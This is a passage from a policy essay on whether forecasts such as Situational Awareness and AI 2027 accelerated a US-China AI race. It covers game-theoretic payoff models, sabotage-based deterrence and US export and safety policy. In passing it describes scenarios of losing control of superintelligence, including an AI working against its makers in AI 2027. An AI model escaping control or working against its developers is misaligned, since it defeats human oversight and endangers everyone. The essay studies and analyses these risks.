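By this arithmetic, better security could widen the American lead without anyone going faster. If keeping American secrets from China moved China's date from 18 months to 24, the lead would double from six months to 12. Aschenbrenner's call to lock down the labs therefore fits his safety argument better than his call for a vast expansion of computing does.

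The leader must also be willing to use up its lead on safety, but Aschenbrenner valued a lead both because it could be militarily decisive and because it would allow caution. A government that spends five months of a six-month lead on safety is only one month ahead when it finishes. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that the United States could make an agreement with China to slow down once the United States was clearly going to win, but China would then have to trust a rival that was about to dominate it.

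Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined how such a decision might go. When OpenBrain's researchers begin to distrust their newest system, the Chinese company is only two months behind, and those who want to continue argue that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead. Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, remarked in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* that the fate of humanity then depends on whether a committee votes six to four or four to six.

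In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity when all capabilities are public, so a larger lead makes it more careful. But Aschenbrenner also wrote that the free world's survival would be at stake, which may increase enmity. For example, if the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.5 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

### Predicting a future the authors hope to avoid

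Kokotajlo and colleagues presented *AI 2027* as an attempt at accurate prediction, "not a recommendation or exhortation". In its fourth footnote, they acknowledged that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, but they emphatically denied doing this and hoped that what they depicted would not happen. They also do not recommend the happier ending they wrote second, although they consider its choice to slow down better than the choice to race.

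They published because they thought a concrete story would raise questions that are easy to miss in vague claims, and because specific predictions would let people judge years later who had been right. Some of what they learned could help with restraint. Kokotajlo told Sun about a war game in which the players used advanced AI to build reliable lie detectors. American and Chinese leaders could then trust a treaty more easily, because they could take daily tests to show that they were not planning to break it. Kokotajlo and his coauthors had not considered this before the game.

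The footnote is good evidence of what the authors wanted, but not of how readers reacted. The columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Characters in the scenario who oppose a slowdown have the same worry. Yet Vance also treated a pause as an open question, which is closer to what the authors hoped for. We can't tell from the interview how much of either attitude came from *AI 2027*, since American officials were hearing about a race with China years earlier.

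### What silence would cost

Kokotajlo told Sun that the charge of self-fulfilling prophecy kept him up at night "a bit", but that he thought the benefits of publishing were far greater. He called it an open secret that many people at AI companies expect something like *AI 2027* and are too busy making it happen to write about it. If so, they learned little from the scenario, while the public and most officials could learn a good deal. A forecast could then prepare the public without speeding up the companies much. This defence is weaker for investors and government officials, many of whom had less inside knowledge but could still fund a faster race or give it political support.

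He compared silence to seeing a cliff ahead and telling nobody, in case the bus driver accelerates. A race has several drivers, though, and each may see the cliff and keep going because the others might not brake. A public warning is therefore most useful if it reaches people who can make everyone in the race slow down together.

Warning a few officials in private instead would reach the people best placed to start a crash programme and leave out citizens who might object to one. Huang reported that Kokotajlo preferred a broad public conversation to a few powerful people exerting influence in private, because he assumed that no responsible, capable people were in charge. Aschenbrenner had a similar view and wrote, in a passage that Axios quoted, that there was "no crack team coming to handle this".

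*AI 2027* illustrates how secrecy can do harm. In its scenario, the public first hears that OpenBrain's AI may be working against its makers in October 2027, when a whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. Allied governments discover that the Americans had shown them only obsolete models. The White House then hurriedly sets up an oversight committee, with little time left to decide anything. Sun, a journalist, described a milder version of the problem, in which reporters and policymakers depend on whoever is willing to explain AI to them, and their views become skewed if well-informed people do not write in public.

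Huang, however, thought that the authors' credentials as forecasters and their smooth narrative made the near future look inevitable to people who had not thought much about AI. A friend who worked in AI safety told her the scenario was depressing. Such discouragement could help those who want to race, because people who feel helpless are unlikely to press for restraint.

Huang also thought Kokotajlo probably underrated his influence. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported almost a million visitors to their website in the first few weeks, so the scenario was reaching people outside the AI companies. She asked why he had not waited until his policy recommendations were ready. He had told her that they would make more sense once people understood where events were heading by default. With a median date of 2028, a delay of a few months would have used up perhaps a tenth of the time he expected to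 have. That is a significant loss, but the delay might still have been worthwhile if the recommendations would have changed how people read the story.

### Ways to publish with less harm

One proposal is to display uncertainty more prominently. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, expected a backlash from readers who misunderstood the prediction, and wished the authors had warned of it more visibly. He guessed that most of the authors put the chance of transformative superintelligence before 2045 at well under 90%, which few readers would infer from a story that ends soon after 2027.

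A story built from the most likely event at each step also tends to leave out delays. Kokotajlo and colleagues illustrate this by supposing that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening. None is likely enough to enter the story, but if the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A median date printed beside the story would account for such delays, but it would do less to calm an official who is prepared to act on a 10% chance of losing the race.

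Conditional forecasts could help more, depending on the condition. Kokotajlo and colleagues invited bets on what would happen if there was an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. Such bets test their picture of takeoff, but they are little help to a reader who wants to prevent one. In their conversation for Reboot, Huang and her interviewer Jessica Dai wanted conditions that people could act on. Dai suggested marking each tipping point in the story with the decision by a company or government that would have changed the outcome. She also imagined a version with many branches, showing where different choices led. An official who could compare the branches would learn of alternatives to racing as well as the deadline implied by a forecast of takeoff in 2027.

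Kokotajlo wanted more branches too. He told Sun that his team was working on two further endings, and that a contest for outside scenarios had attracted only about 15 entries, most of them poor.

Huang and Dai also wanted the authors to say what they hoped would happen. Dai pointed out that climate scientists often present their projections together with the action they think necessary. Kokotajlo was planning something similar, a policy playbook with its own branch of the scenario to show his recommendations in practice. Stating a clear aim makes a warning harder to mistake for a plan, but it encourages restraint only if restraint is the aim, and Aschenbrenner's stated aim was that "the United States must win".

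## The view that a believed forecast gives states reason to hold back

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that even a government that believes everything Aschenbrenner predicted about superintelligence should reject his conclusion that the United States must win the race to it. They reason from the same assumptions as the case for racing, and take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence. If they are right, a forecast that governments believe could delay takeoff instead of bringing it forward.

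### How the prize brings the danger

Katzke and Futerman say the case for racing assumes that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, even over nuclear-armed rivals, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should expect a race to risk war and loss of control of the AI, and to threaten democracy at home.

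An American project risks war because a nuclear power that is about to lose its deterrent has reason to attack first. China could strike American data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that the war stayed limited. The project would avoid this risk only if China did not understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if China expected to win. But if China did not understand the stakes, the United States would have no reason to race. Secrecy is unlikely because rivals can observe construction and electricity use. If China expected to win, the race would have to be very close, so the United States would have no lead that it could use to work on safety. Better protection against spies would keep China from catching up by stealing the research, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

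The risk of losing control comes from the speed of progress. A lead is likely to be decisive only if takeoff is fast, but faster progress gives developers less time to adapt their methods of control, and a method that works on one system may fail on a far more capable successor. A failure would also be worse, because an AI that could defeat foreign armies could also defeat its owner's army.

Even an AI that stayed under control would threaten democracy. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup far easier. A race would also require haste and secrecy, leaving little room for public oversight. An American victory might therefore destroy the liberal democracy that Aschenbrenner wanted to protect.

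The strongest part of this argument is the link between the prize and loss of control, because the same speed produces both. War is a less certain result. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, but they think an attack would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

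Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, add that solving the control problem would not make a race safe. They list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and only one starts with an AI whose goals its makers did not intend. The others are misuse by the people in charge, preventive war, a series of disruptions that together cause society to collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to obedient AI systems. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

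They also doubt that leading in AI would let a country dominate its rivals, though Katzke and Futerman accept that it would. A country whose AI has reached level 30 on some scale might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. Rivals can keep the gap small by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres. An intelligence explosion could widen the gap, but it might leave no human in control of the winning AI.

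### When the danger outweighs the prize

Supporters of racing often see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice for each state whatever its rival does. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers turn it into a trust dilemma, in which each state does best to match its rival's choice.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same result in steps. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 to a state, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2, and holding back alone 0. The danger lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, doubts about the prize lower that of racing alone from 4 to 3, and the benefits of cooperation raise that of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Only the order of these values matters, and the danger alone does not change it. But they count the danger only when both states race, though a state that races alone can also lose control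 of its AI.

An example with invented numbers applies the danger to both cases. Suppose that the status quo is worth 0 to each of two states, winning is worth 100, losing −50 and a catastrophe −1000. The risk of catastrophe is p, whether one state races or both do. If both race and avoid a catastrophe, each wins half the time, so the race is worth 25 to each on average. This gives

both race: 25(1 − p) − 1000p = 25 − 1025p

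race alone: 100(1 − p) − 1000p = 100 − 1100p

hold back alone: −50(1 − p) − 1000p = −50 − 950p.

Rounded to whole numbers, the values to one state are:

| Risk of catastrophe | Both hold back | Both race | Race alone | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 15 | 89 | −60 |
| 5% | 0 | −26 | 45 | −98 |
| 12% | 0 | −98 | −32 | −164 |

A mutual race becomes worse than mutual restraint once the risk p exceeds 25/1025, or about 2.4%. Racing alone becomes worse than mutual restraint once p exceeds 100/1100, or about 9.1%. Between these figures the states face a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off holding back but each is tempted to race. Above 9.1%, a state should hold back if it expects its rival to do so, but it still does better by racing if the rival races. At a risk of 12%, for example, joining the race yields −98, while holding back alone yields −164.

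Joining is the better choice at every level of p because the example assumes that a second racer adds no risk. If joining instead raises the risk of catastrophe by d, the state gains 75(1 − p) from its chance of winning but loses 1025d, so it should hold back if d exceeds 75(1 − p)/1025. That threshold is 7.3 percentage points when p is close to zero and 6.4 points when p is 12%. A second racer could plausibly add about seven points, since it creates another AI that might escape control and pressures the first racer to hurry.

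Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race whatever happens. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

In this example, when officials believe the risk is 5%, each state is better off racing whatever its rival does. If a forecast convinces them that the risk is 12%, each state does better to hold back as long as its rival does too. If a forecast instead convinces them that winning is worth 200 rather than 100, or that they are more likely to win, racing remains the better choice at a 5% risk.

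A larger prize can, however, offset a warning about risk. If the value of winning doubles, the risk needed to make racing alone a bad choice rises from 9.1% to 16.7%. Officials who learn from an essay that the prize is twice as large as they thought and the risk is 12% would still be tempted to race. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* both describe a decisive prize and serious danger, so their effect depends partly on which one readers take more seriously.

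### How much trust restraint requires

Even when restraint is the best reply to restraint, a state has to be confident enough in its rival's restraint. In the worked example, it needs to see at least a 67% chance that its rival will hold back if the risk is 12%, but only a one-in-three chance if the risk is 20%. Katzke and Futerman make the same point in general terms and conclude that inspections need not be perfect. They assign each state a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for a mutual race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will.

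This conclusion depends heavily on how much a state fears losing. Katzke and Futerman assume that a government sees being at a rival's mercy as a worst-case outcome, as bad as human extinction. On that assumption, losing in the worked example would be worth −1000 instead of −50. Racing alone would still stop being worthwhile at a risk of 9.1%, but at 12% a state would need to be 94% sure that its rival would hold back, instead of 67%. A forecast that the loser will be dominated forever can therefore make restraint much harder, even for officials who accept the danger.

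Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational state goes ahead with building superintelligence. The United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance China will build it. It considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as a loss of control, so it prefers a 10% risk to a 20% one. Restraint would be the better choice only if an agreement reduced the chance of Chinese superintelligence to below 10%.

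### A model of two unequal states

The worked example treats the two states as equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard, each of which either races or pauses. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins. The paper bases the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51% of respondents gave such a disaster at least a 10% chance. It has not yet been peer reviewed.

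A safe victory is worth 1 to a state, a rival's safe victory 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is what Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. A state that races against a pausing rival improves its chances. When the two are equally capable and σ is 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%.

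For equally capable states, the formulas give these minimum values of C:

| | To pause if the rival pauses | To pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they face a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. Pausing while a rival races can make sense because the pausing state still has an 18% chance of winning safely. That chance lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12.3%, so joining the race would add 2.7 percentage points. If a catastrophe is bad enough, avoiding that extra risk is worth more than a better chance of victory.

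When one state is ahead, a warning that both believe may restrain only the leader. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, C is 2, and the other values are those in the first row. The leader then pauses even if the laggard races, and the laggard races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". The leader's pause would still delay takeoff if the laggard is slow, but it would also give the less careful state a better chance of building superintelligence first.

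Roussel and colleagues conclude that states are more likely to race if they are certain that superintelligence is possible. This would be evidence against publishing confident forecasts, but σ doesn't quite measure that certainty. Somebody always wins in the model, and σ determines how reliably a lead or a shortcut decides the winner. The result therefore supports a narrower worry, that forecasts encourage racing when they describe a small lead as decisive. Because somebody wins even when both states pause, a pause in the model is closer to a slow, careful contest than to a permanent ban.

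The model assumes that both states know how bad a catastrophe would be and choose only once. Roussel and colleagues list these assumptions as limitations, and the first matters more here because a forecast works by changing what people believe. They argue separately that governments increasingly see the danger, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that countries have founded since 2023. That is evidence of concern, but a government can pay for safety tests and race at the same time.

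### Threatening to sabotage a rival

A state that expects its rival to race could also threaten to wreck the rival's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each side holds back from a bid for superintelligence because it expects the other to disable the attempt, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the threat is to strike before the rival's AI is finished rather than to retaliate after an attack.

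In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal against its critics, arguing that powerful states would consider sabotage anyway if a rival came close to superintelligence. They want to make this less volatile by having states explain in advance what would provoke them and how they would escalate. They suggest treating fully autonomous AI research, the start of an intelligence explosion, as one red line. They also expect states that can already threaten each other's projects to be more willing to accept inspections.

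Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, object that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or suffers an attack, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. The worked example supports this objection. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 45. If sabotage succeeds 80% of the time and only restores the status quo, racing is still worth 0.2 × 45 = 9. The threat deters the state only if a sabotaged attempt also leaves it more than about 11 worse off than the status quo. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against attack would be expensive, and that the threat would be useful even if it only slowed a determined rival or pushed it towards safer methods.

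David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that autonomous AI research might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected an intelligence explosion lasting roughly a year, which would leave time for sabotage. But the threat of sabotage would be least reliable in the fastest takeoffs, where a small lead matters most.

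Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage could delay superintelligence but not prevent it, because better chips and algorithms would eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. They also worry that as AI projects become harder to hack, missiles may become the only way to stop one. A state might then fire them because it wrongly believed its rival was training a decisive system. They leave open whether such a standoff would carry a higher risk of nuclear war than a race.

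Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger of escalation comes from the race to superintelligence, not their proposal. That is a good answer if states would attack one another's projects anyway. But if Rendall and colleagues are right that nuclear powers would be reluctant to attack, encouraging them to threaten sabotage adds a danger that might not otherwise exist.

This kind of deterrence also depends on forecasts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that it works only if leaders on both sides already believe that advanced AI is either decisive or extremely dangerous. A government that dismissed such predictions would not understand why its rival was threatening its data centres. But a mistaken forecast that a rival was only weeks from superintelligence could provoke an attack.

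### When states believe in the prize but doubt the danger

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes in a decisive advantage should also believe in the danger, but officials may not see the connection. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely but also leads them to underestimate the risk of losing control. The weaker belief that better AI brings power is easier to accept. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that his administration worries about whether superintelligence would share human goals. In the worked example, an official who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% would prefer even a mutual race to the status quo.

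Officials who believe the danger is real may still race. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that governments might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind. That choice could be rational if the rival is sure to race and joining in adds little risk.

One government that doubts the danger can be enough to cause a race. Suppose, in the worked example, that the United States puts the risk of catastrophe at 12% and China puts it at 5%. China then races whatever the United States does, and the best American reply is to race too. An alarming forecast that persuaded only the United States would therefore not bring restraint, even though it would have done so if China had believed it too.

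Rendall and colleagues recommend that states share research on keeping AI under control, since none of them benefits if a rival loses control of its AI. They note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about technology that prevents the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such research would make a race less dangerous, which could make racing more attractive. If it reduced the risk from 12% to 5% in the worked example, each state would again be tempted to race alone.

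### Checking that a rival holds back

Katzke and Futerman draw on research into why arms control is rare. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping an agreement without exposing its military secrets. This balance is easiest to achieve when inspectors can distinguish a weapon from civilian technology and when the weapon is not part of the wider economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and states could keep these separate from the computers that run their military AI.

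However, a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027* begins when a company uses its AI for AI research, and satellites can't distinguish a data centre that does this from one that serves customers. Inspectors would need to know what the computers were doing. AI companies already restrict such information, as Anthropic did with METR's report. Katzke and Futerman suggest adding whistleblowers, independent auditors and monitoring built into the chips themselves.

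Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that inspections would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. They expect that, in the long run, better algorithms will make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. An agreement that relied on counting large data centres would then stop working, although by then it might have delayed takeoff by years and given researchers time to make AI safer.

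Officials who believe both that a race is dangerous and that takeoff is two years away may also decide that there is too little time to negotiate a treaty and set up inspections. They would then have to guess whether the rival will hold back.

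## What the forecasts changed in government policy

American policy since 2022 is largely consistent with officials having believed the forecasts, but commercial lobbying and ordinary rivalry with China could have produced the same policies. The government limited China's access to advanced chips, and a commission that advises Congress proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order on AI safety because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

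Evidence that a forecast influenced a later policy could include policymakers citing the forecast or saying afterwards that it changed their minds. The most convincing evidence would be a policy that makes sense only to someone who expects a fast takeoff. A government that wants AI for trade and weapons has good reason to subsidise chip factories, but little reason to spend a wartime budget on reaching AGI a few months before a rival.

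Timing alone is weak evidence that *Situational Awareness* influenced government policy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer sees a 20% chance that the essay influenced some official body. The body would be 60% likely to call for an AI race if influenced and 40% likely if not, since politicians had been calling for one for years. When the call comes, the observer should raise the estimate to about 27%. If influenced bodies cite the essay 30% of the time and others 3% of the time, finding a citation raises the estimate to about 79%. Finding none lowers it only to about 21%, because most influenced bodies would not have cited the essay either.

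### Race policy before the essays

American talk of an AI race began seven years before either essay. After China's State Council announced in 2017 that the country aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones, according to Transformer. The AI Now Institute recalled in *US-China AI Race* that the talk was common enough by 2019 to attract critics, and found that its most vocal proponents came mostly from the technology industry and the defence establishment.

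Some of this talk became official advice in 2021. The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not prepared for Chinese competition. It recommended more federal money for research, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration imposed broad controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Aschenbrenner published his essay 20 months later, so neither he nor Kokotajlo can have caused the policy.

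But older expectations about AI may have contributed. *WIRED* traced the key work on the controls to a few people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and had also worked at Schmidt's commission. People with this background knew AI might become decisive without reading an essay about it in 2024. If their expectations influenced the controls, forecasts of powerful AI affected policy earlier than most critics of the two essays suppose, and did so through the careers of people who believed them rather than through bestselling predictions.

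But more familiar motives could also explain the controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the US government first restricted particular firms, then widened those restrictions into controls on semiconductors. A government that worried only about Chinese drones and missiles might have done the same. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviewed academic and policy writing and found that officials and commentators mainly treated AI as a security matter for two reasons that don't depend on an intelligence explosion: AI has both civilian and military uses, and they saw an ideological contest with China.

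### AGI reaches the White House

AGI became more important to the argument after ChatGPT appeared. According to Transformer, senior members of the Biden administration grew concerned about it, and three ideas spread among policymakers: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Together, these ideas amount to a fast-takeoff forecast. The administration adopted a strategy of slowing China down by restricting its supply of chips.

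The best evidence of what officials thought comes from two Axios reporters, who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff came back to China. The officials also worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but in private they described keeping China from winning as the aim behind every move. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that Biden used his farewell address that month to call for safeguards and to insist that America, not China, must lead in AI. These remarks show that officials cared about a race, but not that a published forecast had persuaded them to.

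Even if a forecast had changed policy, it need not have been Aschenbrenner's. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a policy group that Transformer lists with Schmidt among the influences on the administration, also predicted that AGI could come very soon. Its *Artificial Intelligence* gave 2025 to 2027 as the earliest dates. In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a group of democracies scale up AI quickly while denying rivals the chips they needed. He credited this strategy to a draft from RAND. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in federal agencies and congressional offices.

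Forecasts of imminent AGI reached the same officials by so many routes that removing any one essay would probably have changed little. Together, the forecasts might still have made a policy much more likely, even if it would have been adopted without *Situational Awareness*.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

The essay more plausibly influenced a proposal made five months after its publication. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the USCC's annual report, set out two measures. Congress would give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give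 AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill orders for them ahead of others.

This was close to what Aschenbrenner had predicted, and some readers suspected that he had helped bring it about. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), an online discussion among people interested in AI safety, one commenter lamented that "we contributed to this" and that many important people had read Aschenbrenner's essay. Another thought Ivanka Trump's sharing the essay online might have mattered more than the commission. But one participant pointed out that the background work predated Aschenbrenner. None of them claimed to have seen the commission at work.

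The commission's text partly supports the doubters. The commission cited no source for its recommendation, and the chapter draws on a hearing from February 2024, four months before the essay appeared. Altman had already used the phrase in his 2017 warning to intelligence officials, and Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 *Politico* article in which Samuel Hammond called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety.

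Yet the chapter's evidence about China does not explain the recommendation, because none of the commission's main findings describes a Chinese attempt to build AGI. The commission found that China was developing AI for economic growth and for military uses such as unmanned vehicles and data processing. It judged that China was having mixed success and that the United States led in total computing power and in AI models. These findings might have supported a proposal for military AI or tighter export controls, so the commissioners probably took the idea of a race to AGI from somewhere else. The source may have been Aschenbrenner, but it could also have been SCSP, the AI companies or Altman's old warning.

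One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, did claim that such a race existed, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). He argued from history that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the American military, so he had another reason to want a large government programme, though he may have been sincere.

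*Situational Awareness* reached people who were writing about a government project. The notes to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) link to the essay, the commission's report and Ivanka Trump's post. The paper treats a national superintelligence project as a serious possibility and raises the concern that Chinese components in its data centres could be used for spying or sabotage. However, the paper is a work about policy, not a government policy itself. The commission could only advise Congress, and it gave no specific plan for the investment.

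### Racing without a belief in AGI

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House AI chief, soon said that R1 proved Trump right, because Biden had held back American companies without asking whether China would do the same. But Trump had promised to undo Biden's AI rules before R1 came out, so Sacks was citing the race with China to defend a decision that R1 could not have caused.

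The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, three months after *AI 2027*, opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The administration planned to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction, discourage state laws on AI and buy more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. These measures aim to get American technology into wide use, and Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's AI advisers, had rejected outright the idea that AGI was imminent. Transformer's account is therefore more convincing than the one in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, where the Union of Concerned Scientists interprets the plan as a single-minded pursuit of AGI.

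Other officials used the race to justify policies that companies wanted anyway. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Ryan Hass notes that the administration used it to explain both its drive for more energy and its limits on regulation. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records similar language from both parties at a Senate hearing in May 2025, where the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". A senator can want to beat China for the sake of jobs, exports or military strength, without expecting a fast AI takeoff.

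In November 2025 Trump came closer to the commission's language when he launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and compared its ambition to that of the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Department of Energy to build a shared platform from government data and the national laboratories' supercomputers. Its purpose was to speed up scientific research with AI, not to build AGI. The order is weak evidence that Trump believed forecasts of a fast takeoff, though the platform could shorten one if it improved chips or AI research.

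The administration's policy on chip exports is the clearest evidence that it did not accept Aschenbrenner's view that computing power would help decide a contest for superintelligence. It loosened the controls several times and allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips, then among its most powerful, to China under certain conditions. If it had shared his view, it should have kept the best chips in or near the United States and out of China. Rendall and colleagues take the looser controls as a sign that the government was not consistently racing.

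Chip sales to the Gulf also went against Aschenbrenner's view. He had asked, rhetorically, whether anyone would do the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* records that in November 2025 the administration approved the export of 70,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A vast data centre, Stargate UAE, was also under construction.

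Sacks wanted the world to use American technology, and thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to develop its own. Nvidia argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Phenomenal World (2025) describes a shift from protecting a lead in chips to using that lead to sell a full range of American AI products abroad. This policy makes sense if market share in AI matters for decades, but much less sense if one country is about to gain permanent dominance.

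### The order that Trump postponed

The AI race appears to have stopped a safety measure in May 2026. On 21 May, Trump called off a signing ceremony for an executive order on AI a few hours before it was due to start, saying that he disliked parts of the text and did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). He added that the order "could have been a blocker" (Mitchell, 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*). He described his decision as a postponement.

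The order would have told security and civilian agencies to use AI to strengthen the government's networks, and let the government see new AI models before release. According to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), companies would have taken part voluntarily. If Trump's explanation is true, the fear of losing a lead was enough to postpone even a voluntary scheme.

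Trump's explanation may be incomplete. Nextgov's anonymous sources said that several technology executives could not attend the ceremony and that the reason for the delay was not entirely clear. Serena Booth, a Brown University computer scientist who once advised a Senate committee, saw the reversal as a sign of competing factions inside the administration. These accounts do not contradict Trump's. If he already had doubts, he might have been more willing to cancel a ceremony that his most important guests could not attend.

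The pressure for the order had come from what AI could already do. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Some of Trump's allies then proposed better ways to give trusted security experts access to such tools. The administration therefore moved towards oversight in response to a demonstrated danger, and the president backed away from it because he wanted to stay ahead of China. Two days before the cancellation, Vice President Vance had said that Trump wanted to win the AI race and that the administration also wanted to protect people.

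Neither Trump nor Vance mentioned AGI or a takeoff date in these remarks, and Trump talked about jobs as well as China. The episode is good evidence that belief in a race can delay safety policy, but much weaker evidence that *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027* contributed to the delay, even though Vance had read *AI 2027*.

### Companies that promoted the race

The companies that stood to gain from these policies may have driven them if the forecasts did not. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the technology industry used the story of a race with China to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Liu's article in Transformer, which draws on the study, uses as evidence what companies said in hearings, advertisements and lobbying documents, what they asked for, and which of their former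 staff and allies went on to make policy. The method is a historical comparison of the companies' arguments and interests with what governments then did.

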